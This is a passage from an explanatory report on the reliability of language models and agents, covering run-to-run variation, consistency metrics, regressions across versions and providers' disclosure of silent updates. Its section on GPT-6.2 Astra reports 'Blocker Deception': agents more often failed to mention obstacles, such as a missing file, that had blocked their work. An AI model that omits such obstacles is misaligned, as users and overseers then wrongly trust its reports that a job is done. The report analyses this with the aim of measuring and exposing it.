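Most rounding differences don't change anything a user would see. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities of individual tokens instead of comparing finished texts. They ran four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of processor, repeating each test 50 times with different questions sharing the batch. About 90% of the probabilities moved by less than 0.01% across the runs, and only about 1% moved by as much as 5%.

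The larger movements occurred where a token's probability lay between about 0.1 and 0.9. Near 0 or 1, the probabilities hardly moved. The raw scores wobbled by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from the formula that converts scores to probabilities. With only two candidate tokens and a temperature of 1, the first has the probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*z*₁ − *z*₂))).

Suppose rounding raises the gap between the two tokens' scores by 0.1. A token at 50% rises to 52.5%, but a token at 99% rises only to 99.1%. At a temperature of 0, the answer changes only if the lower-scoring token overtakes the other, so the two must be nearly tied. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 50.0% and "butter" 49.9%, a tiny change in the arithmetic can reverse their order, and the rest of the recipe may then differ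 too.

If the model strongly favours one date, the accountant will get that date every time, whether it is right or wrong. If the model gives 31 January and 28 February nearly equal probability, the date the accountant sees may depend on other people's traffic. Longer answers have more opportunities for a near-tie. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), who tested models' command of 30 languages in *M-GATE*, add that reasoning models are the most susceptible to this variation, because an early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning.

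Fu and colleagues found that larger batches increased the variation, while model size, which ranged from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, made little difference. They suggest that a tester could estimate a model's sensitivity from the token probabilities in a single run, but this doesn't work for models whose providers withhold those probabilities. Their experiments used short English exam questions and one processor at a time. Large commercial models run on many processors, which may add variation.

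### Scoring repeated runs

Users usually want to know whether a task will succeed again, and rarely need the wording to be identical. Testers therefore run each task several times and record its success rate, *p*. Two common measures summarise these rates. Pass@*k* is the chance of at least one success in *k* runs, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* runs succeed. For a single task with independent runs, they are 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and *p*^*k*. Testers then average each measure over the tasks.

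Outcome consistency comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. It is the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)². A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Suppose a tester gives an assistant three bookkeeping tasks and runs each one five times:

| Task | Successes in five runs | *p* | At least one success | All five succeed | (2*p* − 1)² |
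|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a filing deadline | 5 | 1.0 | yes | yes | 1.00 |
| Reconcile two ledgers | 3 | 0.6 | yes | no | 0.04 |
| Amend an old return | 0 | 0.0 | no | no | 1.00 |
| Average | | 53% | pass@5 = 67% | pass^5 = 33% | 0.68 |

Pass@*k* suits work in which someone can recognise a good result and discard the rest, while pass^*k* suits work that nobody will check. Outcome consistency measures only how predictable a model's success is, not how often it succeeds. The earlier model A, which is right 90% of the time on every task, scores 0.64, and model B, which either always succeeds or always fails on a given task, scores 1.

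A few runs give only a rough value of *p*. To estimate pass^*k* from *n* runs with *c* successes, testers count the share of possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The ledger task succeeded in three of five runs, so both runs succeeded in three of the ten possible pairs, and its estimated pass^2 is 30%. Outcome consistency comes out too high when runs are few. A task that truly succeeds half the time should score 0, but over five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because chance alone rarely splits the results evenly.

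### Two years of agents

Rabanser and colleagues applied these ideas to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ranged from older models such as GPT-4 Turbo to newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents, using tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The team tested them on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

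Each agent attempted every task five times, at a temperature of 0 where the model allowed it. The team also used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each instruction, and tested how the agents performed when tools failed 20% of the time or returned data in an unfamiliar format. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to these changes, and how well the confidence ratings predicted success.

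Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months of releases, but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, so outcome consistency stayed low. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA.

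Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs diverge more. The formula may also contribute, because a small model that fails a task five times out of five scores 1, while a larger one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. Most users would still prefer the larger model, so a fall in consistency can be a side effect of progress on hard tasks.

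Broken tools and changed formats had little effect on most agents, but some models were still sensitive to how instructions were worded. This is odd, because rewording an instruction doesn't change the task, while a failed tool is a real obstacle. The newest models generally handled rewording somewhat better.

Recent models' stated confidence matched their success rates much more closely than earlier models' did, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination, or how well confidence ratings separated successes from failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones.

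Safety also improved. The most capable recent models broke fewer of the airline's rules, and most violations were minor. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The team left safety out of the overall score so that a good average couldn't hide a rare but severe failure.

The agents looked more accurate and better calibrated on the benchmark's 26 error-free airline tasks than on all 50, because a faulty answer key makes a confident correct answer look overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve, so faulty answer keys don't explain why agents succeed on one run and fail on the next.

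The study covers only two benchmarks, each with one set of software connecting the model to its tools. A language model judged the safety violations, and other researchers might reasonably choose different measures. Rabanser and colleagues also say that a temperature of 0 may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the temperature that maximises accuracy.

The comparison may also hide some improvement in consistency over time, because the models ran at different settings. Reasoning models, which are more common among the recent releases, ran at their defaults because they offer no temperature control, while the other models ran without deliberate sampling. The study also doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

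Measuring reliability separately from accuracy is most informative on tasks that models can do but haven't mastered, and developers keep building harder benchmarks full of such tasks. When a model is right 60% of the time on average, its outcome consistency can be anything from 0.04 to 1, depending on how its failures are spread. At 99% accuracy, the score can't be below 0.96. One possible objection is that reliability needs no separate measure because a capable enough model will also be reliable. This is slightly stronger than Rabanser and colleagues allow, since they accept it only for a model that never fails.

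### Agents that use a computer

Consistency matters even more when an agent acts on a user's computer, because a failed run can leave a spreadsheet half-edited. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in desktop software and web browsers. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. On about 42% of the tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

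These failures were heavily concentrated in some tasks. In a separate set of three runs per task, the GPT-5 agent succeeded 57.6% of the time. If every task had that success rate, the agent would solve 19% of them in all three runs. It solved 45.4%. Like model B, it was reliable on a large group of tasks.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues looked for the causes of this variation. Cosmetic changes to the desktop that did not affect the task lowered the share of tasks Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three attempts from 61.2% to 55.7%. Vague instructions also mattered, because an agent could interpret a request in several reasonable ways, only some of which the benchmark would accept. When the researchers spelled out what counted as success, the share rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for the GPT-5 agent and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude.

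Feedback after a failed attempt helped more than clearer instructions. When Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open model, was given up to five retries and an explanation of what had gone wrong, its share rose from 35.7% to 63.4%. The researchers wrote both the instructions and the feedback with help from the benchmark's grading software, which ordinary users don't have. But users know what they want, and some of the inconsistency they see may occur because they didn't say it.

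Agents also varied in how they planned. Giving the GPT-5 agent a plan drawn from its earlier runs, and then refining that plan, raised its share further, from 57.6% to 65.1%. The same method made Claude slightly less reliable, possibly because Claude often solved tasks by writing code, and the software that reviewed its runs had trouble detecting the code's effects.

### Why overall scores can stay stable

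Other studies have found that repeated runs hardly change the overall result. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) asked GPT-5 three times to write 258 test cases for 43 software requirements. About 96% of the cases were valid each time. In *MemCode* (2026), a study of long-term memory for agents, six runs with GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of 0 scored within 0.84 percentage points of one another on 1,540 questions.

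Burkert and colleagues compared a single run at a temperature of 0 with the average of three runs at the default temperature, using five models and 600 items for each of two tasks, grammar and translation. They counted two scores as equivalent if the difference was reliably smaller than 5% of the scale. Four of the five models met this standard on each task. The differences in the exceptions were small. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 3.4 points lower on grammar at its default temperature than at 0.

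Some reruns have varied more. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites work from 2024 that found accuracy varied by up to 15% between supposedly deterministic runs of five models. But individual answers can vary even when the average is very stable. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which a model always gets 700 right, always gets 100 wrong, and answers the other 200 as if by tossing a coin. It will score about 80% every time, and two runs will typically differ by only one percentage point. Yet about 100 answers will change between right and wrong, with the changes in each direction nearly cancelling out.

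Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, found this pattern in practice. They asked open models each multiple-choice question ten times, and called a model consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. The table shows some of their results on a general-knowledge test.

| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Typical variation between runs | Questions answered consistently | Questions answered consistently but wrongly |
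|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 64.5% | 0.2 points | 79% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 61.6% | 0.3 points | 50% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 0.1 points | 98% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 0.1 points | 94% | 16% |

At a temperature of 1, the smaller Llama model's overall score barely changed between runs, but it answered only half of the questions consistently. The larger model was much more consistent, which seems to contradict the finding that larger agents are often less consistent. The difference probably comes from the tasks, since a multiple-choice question needs only one letter, while an agent makes dozens of decisions and can reach the same goal in many ways.

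GPT-5's test cases also varied between runs, but less. The number of valid cases stayed the same in all three runs for 33 of the 43 requirements and changed for the other ten. Some mistakes recurred in every run. For the rule "A professor cannot teach colleagues", GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, as many students do, and all nine cases it wrote to break the rule were invalid.

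A published score that holds steady over several runs is therefore good evidence of how well the model will do over the next thousand questions of the same kind, but much weaker evidence of whether it will answer the accountant's twenty-first question correctly.

### Whether determinism would help

Engineers have made deterministic output much more practical since 2025. *Vosti* (2026) reports that two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes intended to remove the effect of batch size, and that DeepSeek uses batch-invariant routines in training its V4 model. But both modes still produced mismatches when *Vosti*'s tests also varied other details, such as whether the server processed a long prompt in pieces or reused earlier work.

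The slowdown from making output deterministic is also shrinking. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a server handling ten ordinary requests lost 56% of its speed when one request that needed deterministic output was added, because all eleven then had to use the slower routines. *CoRun* (2026) avoids most of those routines by keeping the size of each job constant, and processes 15% to 324% more text in the same time than the batch-invariant approach.

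Repeatable output lets a developer reproduce a fault, fix it and confirm that the fix worked, and it lets an auditor check that a recorded answer came from a particular model. Repeatability can also matter for fairness. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves the same refund request three times out of five, so two customers in identical circumstances can get different decisions. Pinhanez and colleagues say that in many countries such treatment may count as deception or discrimination.

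Joshi and colleagues argue against making a model repeat its answers exactly. A model represents a range of possible answers, they say, and showing only one hides its uncertainty. Some methods improve accuracy by sampling several lines of reasoning and taking a vote, which requires the samples to vary. Rare dangerous outputs may appear only when testers sample many times. If responses are fixed, an attacker who finds one harmful prompt can also reuse it with certainty. They would rather keep the range of answers and their meaning stable than have every word repeat.

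Much of this argument is about always choosing the most likely token, which deterministic arithmetic doesn't require. *Vosti*'s definition requires the same output only when the random draw starts from the same state. A tester could draw a thousand different answers from a thousand starting states and still reproduce each one. This keeps the variety that Joshi and colleagues value and removes only the differences caused by other users' traffic.

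Their objection is stronger against the common practice of testing at a temperature of 0. At that setting, the model always gets a question right if it would otherwise do so 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it would otherwise be right 40% of the time. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, cites a true-or-false example in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the expected score from 67% to 75% and tripled the variance of the estimate.

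Making a model's output deterministic doesn't by itself make an agent dependable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three smaller computer-use models at a temperature of 0 with batch-invariant routines. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. All three models still solved some tasks on one run and failed them on another, presumably because the desktop didn't behave identically each time.

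When a question has one right answer, getting different answers on repeated runs shows that at least one is wrong. Users lose this warning when a model repeats the same wrong answer, as the larger Llama model did nearly every time on 18% of questions.

A deterministic model can also give different answers when a question is reworded. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a model sorted research questions in astronomy into categories at a temperature of 0. Identical reruns agreed on 93% to 97% of the labels and scored between 0.90 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered the score to about 0.7. Replacing the category names with neutral codes, while keeping the same definitions, lowered it to about 0.56. An accountant who asks "What is the filing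 deadline?" ten times and gets the same date each time might still get a different one by asking "When do I have to file?"

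## Comparisons of versions: what improves and what gets worse

A user who has learned where the old version was reliable needs to know which answers changed in the new one, even when the new one scores higher on average.

Suppose version 1 of the accountant's assistant answers 80 of 100 typical questions correctly, always the same 80. Version 2 answers 85 correctly, because it fixes nine old mistakes and makes four new ones.

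| | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Version 1 wrong | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Version 2 gets four of the 80 previously safe questions wrong. An accountant who knows version 1 well looks up the 20 unreliable answers and leaves the other 80 unchecked, so no wrong date reaches a client. If the accountant keeps the same habits with version 2, four wrong dates reach clients and nine of the 20 look-ups are unnecessary. A colleague who never learned the pattern and checks nothing sees errors fall from 20 to 15. The update hurts the user whose trust was best calibrated, so a better model can make a person and a model work worse together.

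If version 1 answers 80% of cases correctly and version 2 answers 85%, the two averages give only the difference between the share of cases fixed and the share broken. The five-point gain could come from fixing 5% of cases and breaking none, or from fixing 20% and breaking 15%. If the two versions' mistakes were independent, version 2 would break 0.80 × 0.15, or 12%, of all cases.

### Two ways to count the changes

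A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, a study of language-model updates from Apple and the University of California, San Diego, use a measure that Yan and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2021. The negative-flip rate over *N* test cases is

NFR = (number of cases where the old version is right and the new one wrong) / *N*.

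In the accountant's example, the rate is 4%. Because the rate divides by all cases, it looks small whenever the old version was weak, even if the update broke most of what worked. A related measure, backward trust compatibility, is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version still gets right, here 76/80, or 95%.

The negative-flip rate also ignores changes from one wrong answer to another. Echterhoff and colleagues think these changes matter because people learn to cope with familiar mistakes. If the assistant always gave last year's date for payroll returns, the accountant would soon learn to spot the error, but might miss a new wrong date.

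A simpler statistic counts every change. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for judging deployed systems, define drift between two versions as

*D* = Pr[*g*₁(*x*) ≠ *g*₂(*x*)],

where *x* is a request and *g* sorts each version's response into an outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. Nobody needs an answer key to compute it. But it doesn't show whether a change was for the better, and it misses any change within one type of outcome. If the accountant's two versions answer all 100 questions, drift between "answers" and "declines" is zero. Counted by right and wrong, it is 13%. Counted by the date given, it lies between 13% and 24%, depending on how many of the 11 repeated failures produce a new wrong date.

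Randomness inflates both measures. When the earlier coin-tossing model answers 1,000 questions twice, about 100 answers change between right and wrong, and about 50 of them would look like negative flips. That 5% rate is higher than version 2's 4%, even though the model hasn't been updated. A tester therefore has to compare two runs of the old version first, or run each case several times under both versions and compare the success rates.

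### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known comparison of versions. It is old now, but its results still show how many different things can change at once. The study compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Both snapshots of each model received the same requests at a temperature of 0.1, which left little room for random variation. The table gives some of the GPT-4 results from the revised version of the study.

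| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a number is prime (1,000 numbers) | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Count "happy" numbers in a range (500 questions) | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Write code for 50 easy programming problems | Passes the tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with surrounding text removed | Passes the tests | 52% | 70% |
| Answer questions that need several Wikipedia passages | Exactly correct | 1.2% | 37.8% |
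| Sit the US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Answer 1,506 opinion-poll questions | Gives an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answer 100 sensitive questions under a known attack | Complies | 78% | 31% |

The prime-number prompt asked the model to think step by step. The March version of GPT-4 did, writing about 640 characters on average, but the June version wrote about four, usually just "No". GPT-4's accuracy fell, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, so anyone who had picked GPT-4 for this task in March would have done better with the cheaper model in June.

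On the medical exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed, although its score fell by only 4.2 points and looks like the most stable of these results. Answers that went from right to wrong (negative flips) must exceed those that went from wrong to right by 4.2 points, and together they can't exceed 12.2% of all answers, so between 4.2% and 8.2% of all answers were negative flips. Some of these changes may be due to chance.

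Chen and colleagues measured how much chance affected answers to the opinion questions. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's opinions changed, while two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% and two runs of the June version on 7.0%. Most of that change therefore came from the update.

They chose the tasks to show that large changes could happen, and don't present the tasks as a fair sample of what people ask. They also cite ChatLog, which recorded ChatGPT's answers over time and found that most shifts on common benchmarks were under 5%.

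### Changed behaviour or lost capability

The first version of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* reported a much larger fall in GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers, from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%.

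They tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite, so they concluded that both versions were guessing and only the guess had changed. They also pointed out that the first version of the study had marked code as failing if it had extra text around it, without checking whether the code itself worked.

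More broadly, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, which companies don't repeat for a finished model. Fine-tuning, which is cheap and frequent, shapes how the model responds and can bring out or suppress a capability. They concluded that all the study's findings were consistent with a change in behaviour and that none showed a loss of capability.

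The revised study added 500 composite numbers and still found a fall from 84% to 51%. The choice of composites probably explains why this result seems to contradict the claim that both versions were guessing. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95% of composites in that range have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately left out composites with such small factors. The March version could identify 16,450 as even, but it seems to have guessed when a number had no small factor.

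The revised figures mostly support the reply on capability. When Chen and colleagues dropped the request to think step by step, GPT-4 counted happy numbers correctly 27% of the time in March and 32% in June. The March version had done better because it wrote out its steps, which the June version had stopped doing. The code results also support the reply, because the June version's programs were better once the formatting marks around them were removed.

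The distinction helps less for a user with an established way of working. A company whose software runs GPT-4's code as soon as it arrives would have seen 26 of 50 programs pass their tests in March and only five in June. At least 21 of the 26 working cases would therefore have broken. A one-line fix to strip the formatting marks around the code would have raised the June total to 35, but the company would first have had to find the cause. Someone reading the same code in a chat window would hardly have noticed the marks and would have seen only the improvement.

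Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can ruin the prompts users have worked hard to find as thoroughly as a loss of capability would. A model's track record with a user covers only how it responded to that user's requests, so it isn't evidence of what the model could have done with better ones.

### How often updates break correct answers

Echterhoff and colleagues had the weights of both versions, so they could measure flips under tighter control than Chen and colleagues, who compared services from outside. They studied four updates of small open models: Llama 1 to 2, Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5, Phi 1 to 1.5 and Phi 1.5 to 2. They fine-tuned the old and new models in the same way for each task, then compared their answers to every test question. The table shows results for HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the sensible continuation of a passage, and GSM8K, a set of school maths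 problems. The last column gives negative flips as a share of the old model's correct answers.

| Update | Task | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative-flip rate | Formerly correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2 | HellaSwag | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 4% |
| Llama 1 to 2 | GSM8K | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | GSM8K | 26.7% | 29.9% | 11.6% | 43% |
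| Phi 1 to 1.5 | GSM8K | 3.4% | 30.0% | 2.0% | 59% |

The first row shows most clearly why relying on averages is risky. Accuracy moved by less than a fifth of a point, yet about one answer in ten went from right to wrong and slightly more went from wrong to right. The last row shows that the negative-flip rate can also make a loss look too small. Phi 1 solved only 3% of the maths problems, so a rate of 2% means that most of the problems it had solved were lost. That matters little in practice, because hardly anyone would have relied on a model with such a low score.

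Echterhoff and colleagues found fewer negative flips, where the old version was right and the new one is wrong, when the new version was much better than the old one. Small, frequent updates, which users are least likely to notice, can therefore cause more of these errors than a large improvement does.

The researchers also tested conversation summaries, which have no single right answer. They scored each summary by how many words it shared with one written by a person. From Llama 1 to Llama 2, the average score rose slightly, but 49% of individual summaries scored lower. Many of those drops wouldn't matter to most readers, since a single different word can change the score.

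These models date from 2023, and the largest has 7 billion parameters. Retraining for each task may itself have caused some of the flips, since two training runs on the same model rarely produce identical results. The flip rates are poor guides to what happens when OpenAI or Anthropic replaces a model today. Current models get nearly everything right on tests as easy as these, and a new version that is 99% accurate can have a negative-flip rate of at most 1%. Negative flips can be much more common on hard tasks, where new versions are still often wrong.

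### Making updates compatible

A developer can train a new model to keep the old one's correct answers. Earlier methods often combined the old and new models, which meant running both. Echterhoff and colleagues propose a method that needs the old model only during training. They start with the new model, already adapted to a task, and train a small add-on further. Training pulls the add-on towards the new model's probabilities where it predicts the next token correctly, and towards the old model's where it doesn't, in case the old model predicted it correctly.

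For Llama's update, this cut the negative-flip rate on HellaSwag by about 40%, from 10.3% to 6.1%. Accuracy also rose, from 72.9% to 79.5%, so some of the improvement came from making fewer mistakes overall. But negative flips on the maths problems fell by only 11% for the same update, and those on HellaSwag rose slightly in the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2. Phi 1 was very poor at maths, and learning from it lowered the new model's accuracy by three points.

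Only someone with both sets of weights can use this method. Customers of a hosted model can instead test an update before adopting it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests that a company write down what its software needs from the model, group its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and hold back any update that falls below the required standard in any group, even if it improves in others. In the paper's example, generated database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and no code may fail a security check.

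A manual test of the idea ran 25 prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models. Code for authentication and databases stayed stable from one model to the next, but output in JSON, a strict format that programs use to exchange data, varied. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in extra information the prompt hadn't asked for.

One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a safety check the next. Chishti and colleagues take this as a hint of a silent update, but chance is at least as plausible with so few runs. For example, a model that passes a test 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of passing it five times in a row.

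A small test set can also miss real damage. If an update breaks one in twenty of the cases a model used to get right, a random sample of 25 of those cases has a 28% chance of including no broken ones. It takes 59 cases to bring that chance below 5%. The accountant could keep a list of 59 questions with known answers and rerun it after each update, if someone announces the update. But a developer with a fixed snapshot can postpone an update that fails the test, while people who use a chat assistant usually can't.

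### Models of different sizes in one family

Companies often sell several sizes of a model under one name, and a product may switch between them to save money, as ChatGPT did with GPT-5.4 mini. Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, asked whether someone who has learned to trust the large model can trust a smaller one in the same way. They compared Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on two tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

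The models were fairly close in accuracy, at 85% to 91% on the first task and 89% to 92% on the second, but their stated confidence differed more. The largest model's confidence averaged 90% on the first task and 94% on the second, close to its accuracy. The two smaller models averaged about 99% on both. The smallest gave nearly every answer the same high confidence, so its confidence barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. A user who had learned to check the largest model's less confident answers would find hardly any to check after switching to the smallest.

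The results differed when confidence was calculated from the models' internal probabilities. On the first task, the smallest model's confidence matched its accuracy best, with an average gap of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 11 for the largest. On the second task, the largest model was best calibrated. Neither a model's size nor its calibration on the other task predicted how well calibrated it was.

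Rai and colleagues also estimated which words in a question most influenced each model's answer. With one method, models of two different sizes typically shared about one of their three most influential words. A second method showed more overlap, especially between the two larger models. This evidence is weaker than the confidence figures because the two methods gave such different results and both have known instabilities.

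Llama 2 is an old family, and Meta trained each size separately. Stated confidence has improved a lot since then, as Rabanser and colleagues found with agents. The gap between sizes may therefore be smaller in current families, but a shared name isn't evidence that it is.

### When expectations fall behind

Most of the failures so far involve too much trust in a new version, but too little trust may be just as common now that models are improving so quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents finish research tasks at the company without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

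Suppose a researcher has a three-hour task and needs an hour to brief the agent and check its work. Each success saves three hours, so the expected saving is 3*p* − 1 hours, where *p* is the agent's success rate. In March, using the agent would have lost the researcher about 19 minutes per task on average, but by October it would have saved about 23 minutes. Someone who sensibly gave up on agents in the spring and never tried them again would now be doing tasks by hand that are worth delegating.

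Keeping a careful record only partly solves the problem. If a researcher had handed over five such tasks a week and success had risen steadily, the average over the whole period would be about 35%, which is 11 points below the actual rate in October. The earlier formula for drifting performance gives a best window of about 60 tasks, or 12 weeks, but the typical error would still be about 8 points.

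The rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A researcher who expected 46% for every type of work would trust the agent far too little with monitoring and too much with this coding. With the same hour of overhead, delegating a three-hour task would save well over an hour on average if it were monitoring, but lose 15 minutes if it were coding.

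These are OpenAI's own estimates of everyday work, and the mix of tasks may have shifted between March and October. People who see agents succeed tend to give them harder jobs. If that happened here, the figures understate how much the agents improved on any given task.

### A mixed update: GPT-6.2 Astra

Averages can hide a change in how a model reports on its own work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. Anyone choosing by that score would switch to GPT-6.2 Astra.

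The alignment results in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* are more mixed. Most scores were about the same as for GPT-6 Astra. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

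This kind of regression is especially bad for calibration because users take the absence of a reported problem as evidence that there was none. Suppose an agent that reconciles the accountant's ledgers meets an obstacle in 10% of jobs and mentions it nine times out of ten. When it reports no problem, the chance that there was one is 0.01/0.91, or about 1%. If a new version mentions obstacles only seven times out of ten, that chance rises to 0.03/0.93, or about 3%. These rates are invented, but the effect is general. The new version could complete more jobs than the old one, yet be less trustworthy when it reports that a job is done.

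The accountant would also have trouble learning this from experience. The tax office will eventually send a letter about a wrong date, but a ledger that the agent reconciled without one month's bank statement may look normal until someone checks it line by line.

OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Developers who use the same model without those instructions may still see the higher rate, so a good record with GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex is only partial evidence of how the model will perform elsewhere.

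## Audits of deployed services: whether outsiders can tell that a model changed

An accountant who wants to rerun test questions after each update first has to know that the model has changed. Either the provider announces the change, or someone outside the company infers it from the model's responses.

### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, assessed nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosts, which run other companies' models for customers. They scored each company on 29 questions, such as whether a customer can choose an exact version that won't change, and each host on four other questions. They answered the questions using public documents, terms of service and ordinary use of the programming interfaces. The table gives some of the results for the nine companies, seven of which also run a chatbot.

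| What the company offers | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Release notes or a change log | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety tests that name the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the model in use is the one tested | 0 of 9 |
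| The name of the snapshot that runs its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

The last row is the one that affects the accountant. Twenty good answers from a chatbot may have come from one version or from three, and the accountant can't tell which from a label such as "GPT-5" because it covers a family of versions.

Developers know more, but they still have to trust the provider, which supplies the model name returned with a response. Nobody outside can check the weights, system prompt and filters behind that name. It can also be hard to match a model to its published safety tests. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but developers request gpt-5-2025-08-07, and OpenAI doesn't state which dated snapshot it tested. Anthropic comes closest to linking the two. It says it tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, although some of its figures for dangerous capabilities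 are the highest across several internal versions.

The host Replicate has a better system, which labels each version of a model with a content hash, a code computed from the model's files. Any change to the files produces a different code. Old versions remain available, so a tester who has recorded the hash can request the same files later. Customers still depend on Replicate to run the version they ask for, but the label can't be reassigned to new files as an alias can. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that fixed, checkable versions are practical.

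One person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence but didn't rescore it, so small gaps between companies mean little. OpenAI has the most points, with 23 out of 37, but Cohere has a slightly higher percentage, with 22 out of the 35 that applied to it. The zeros are more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples, and a single one would have overturned any of these zeros. The scorecard measures only disclosure, so a company's score doesn't show how often it changes its models or whether those changes break its customers' software.

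### Names that move

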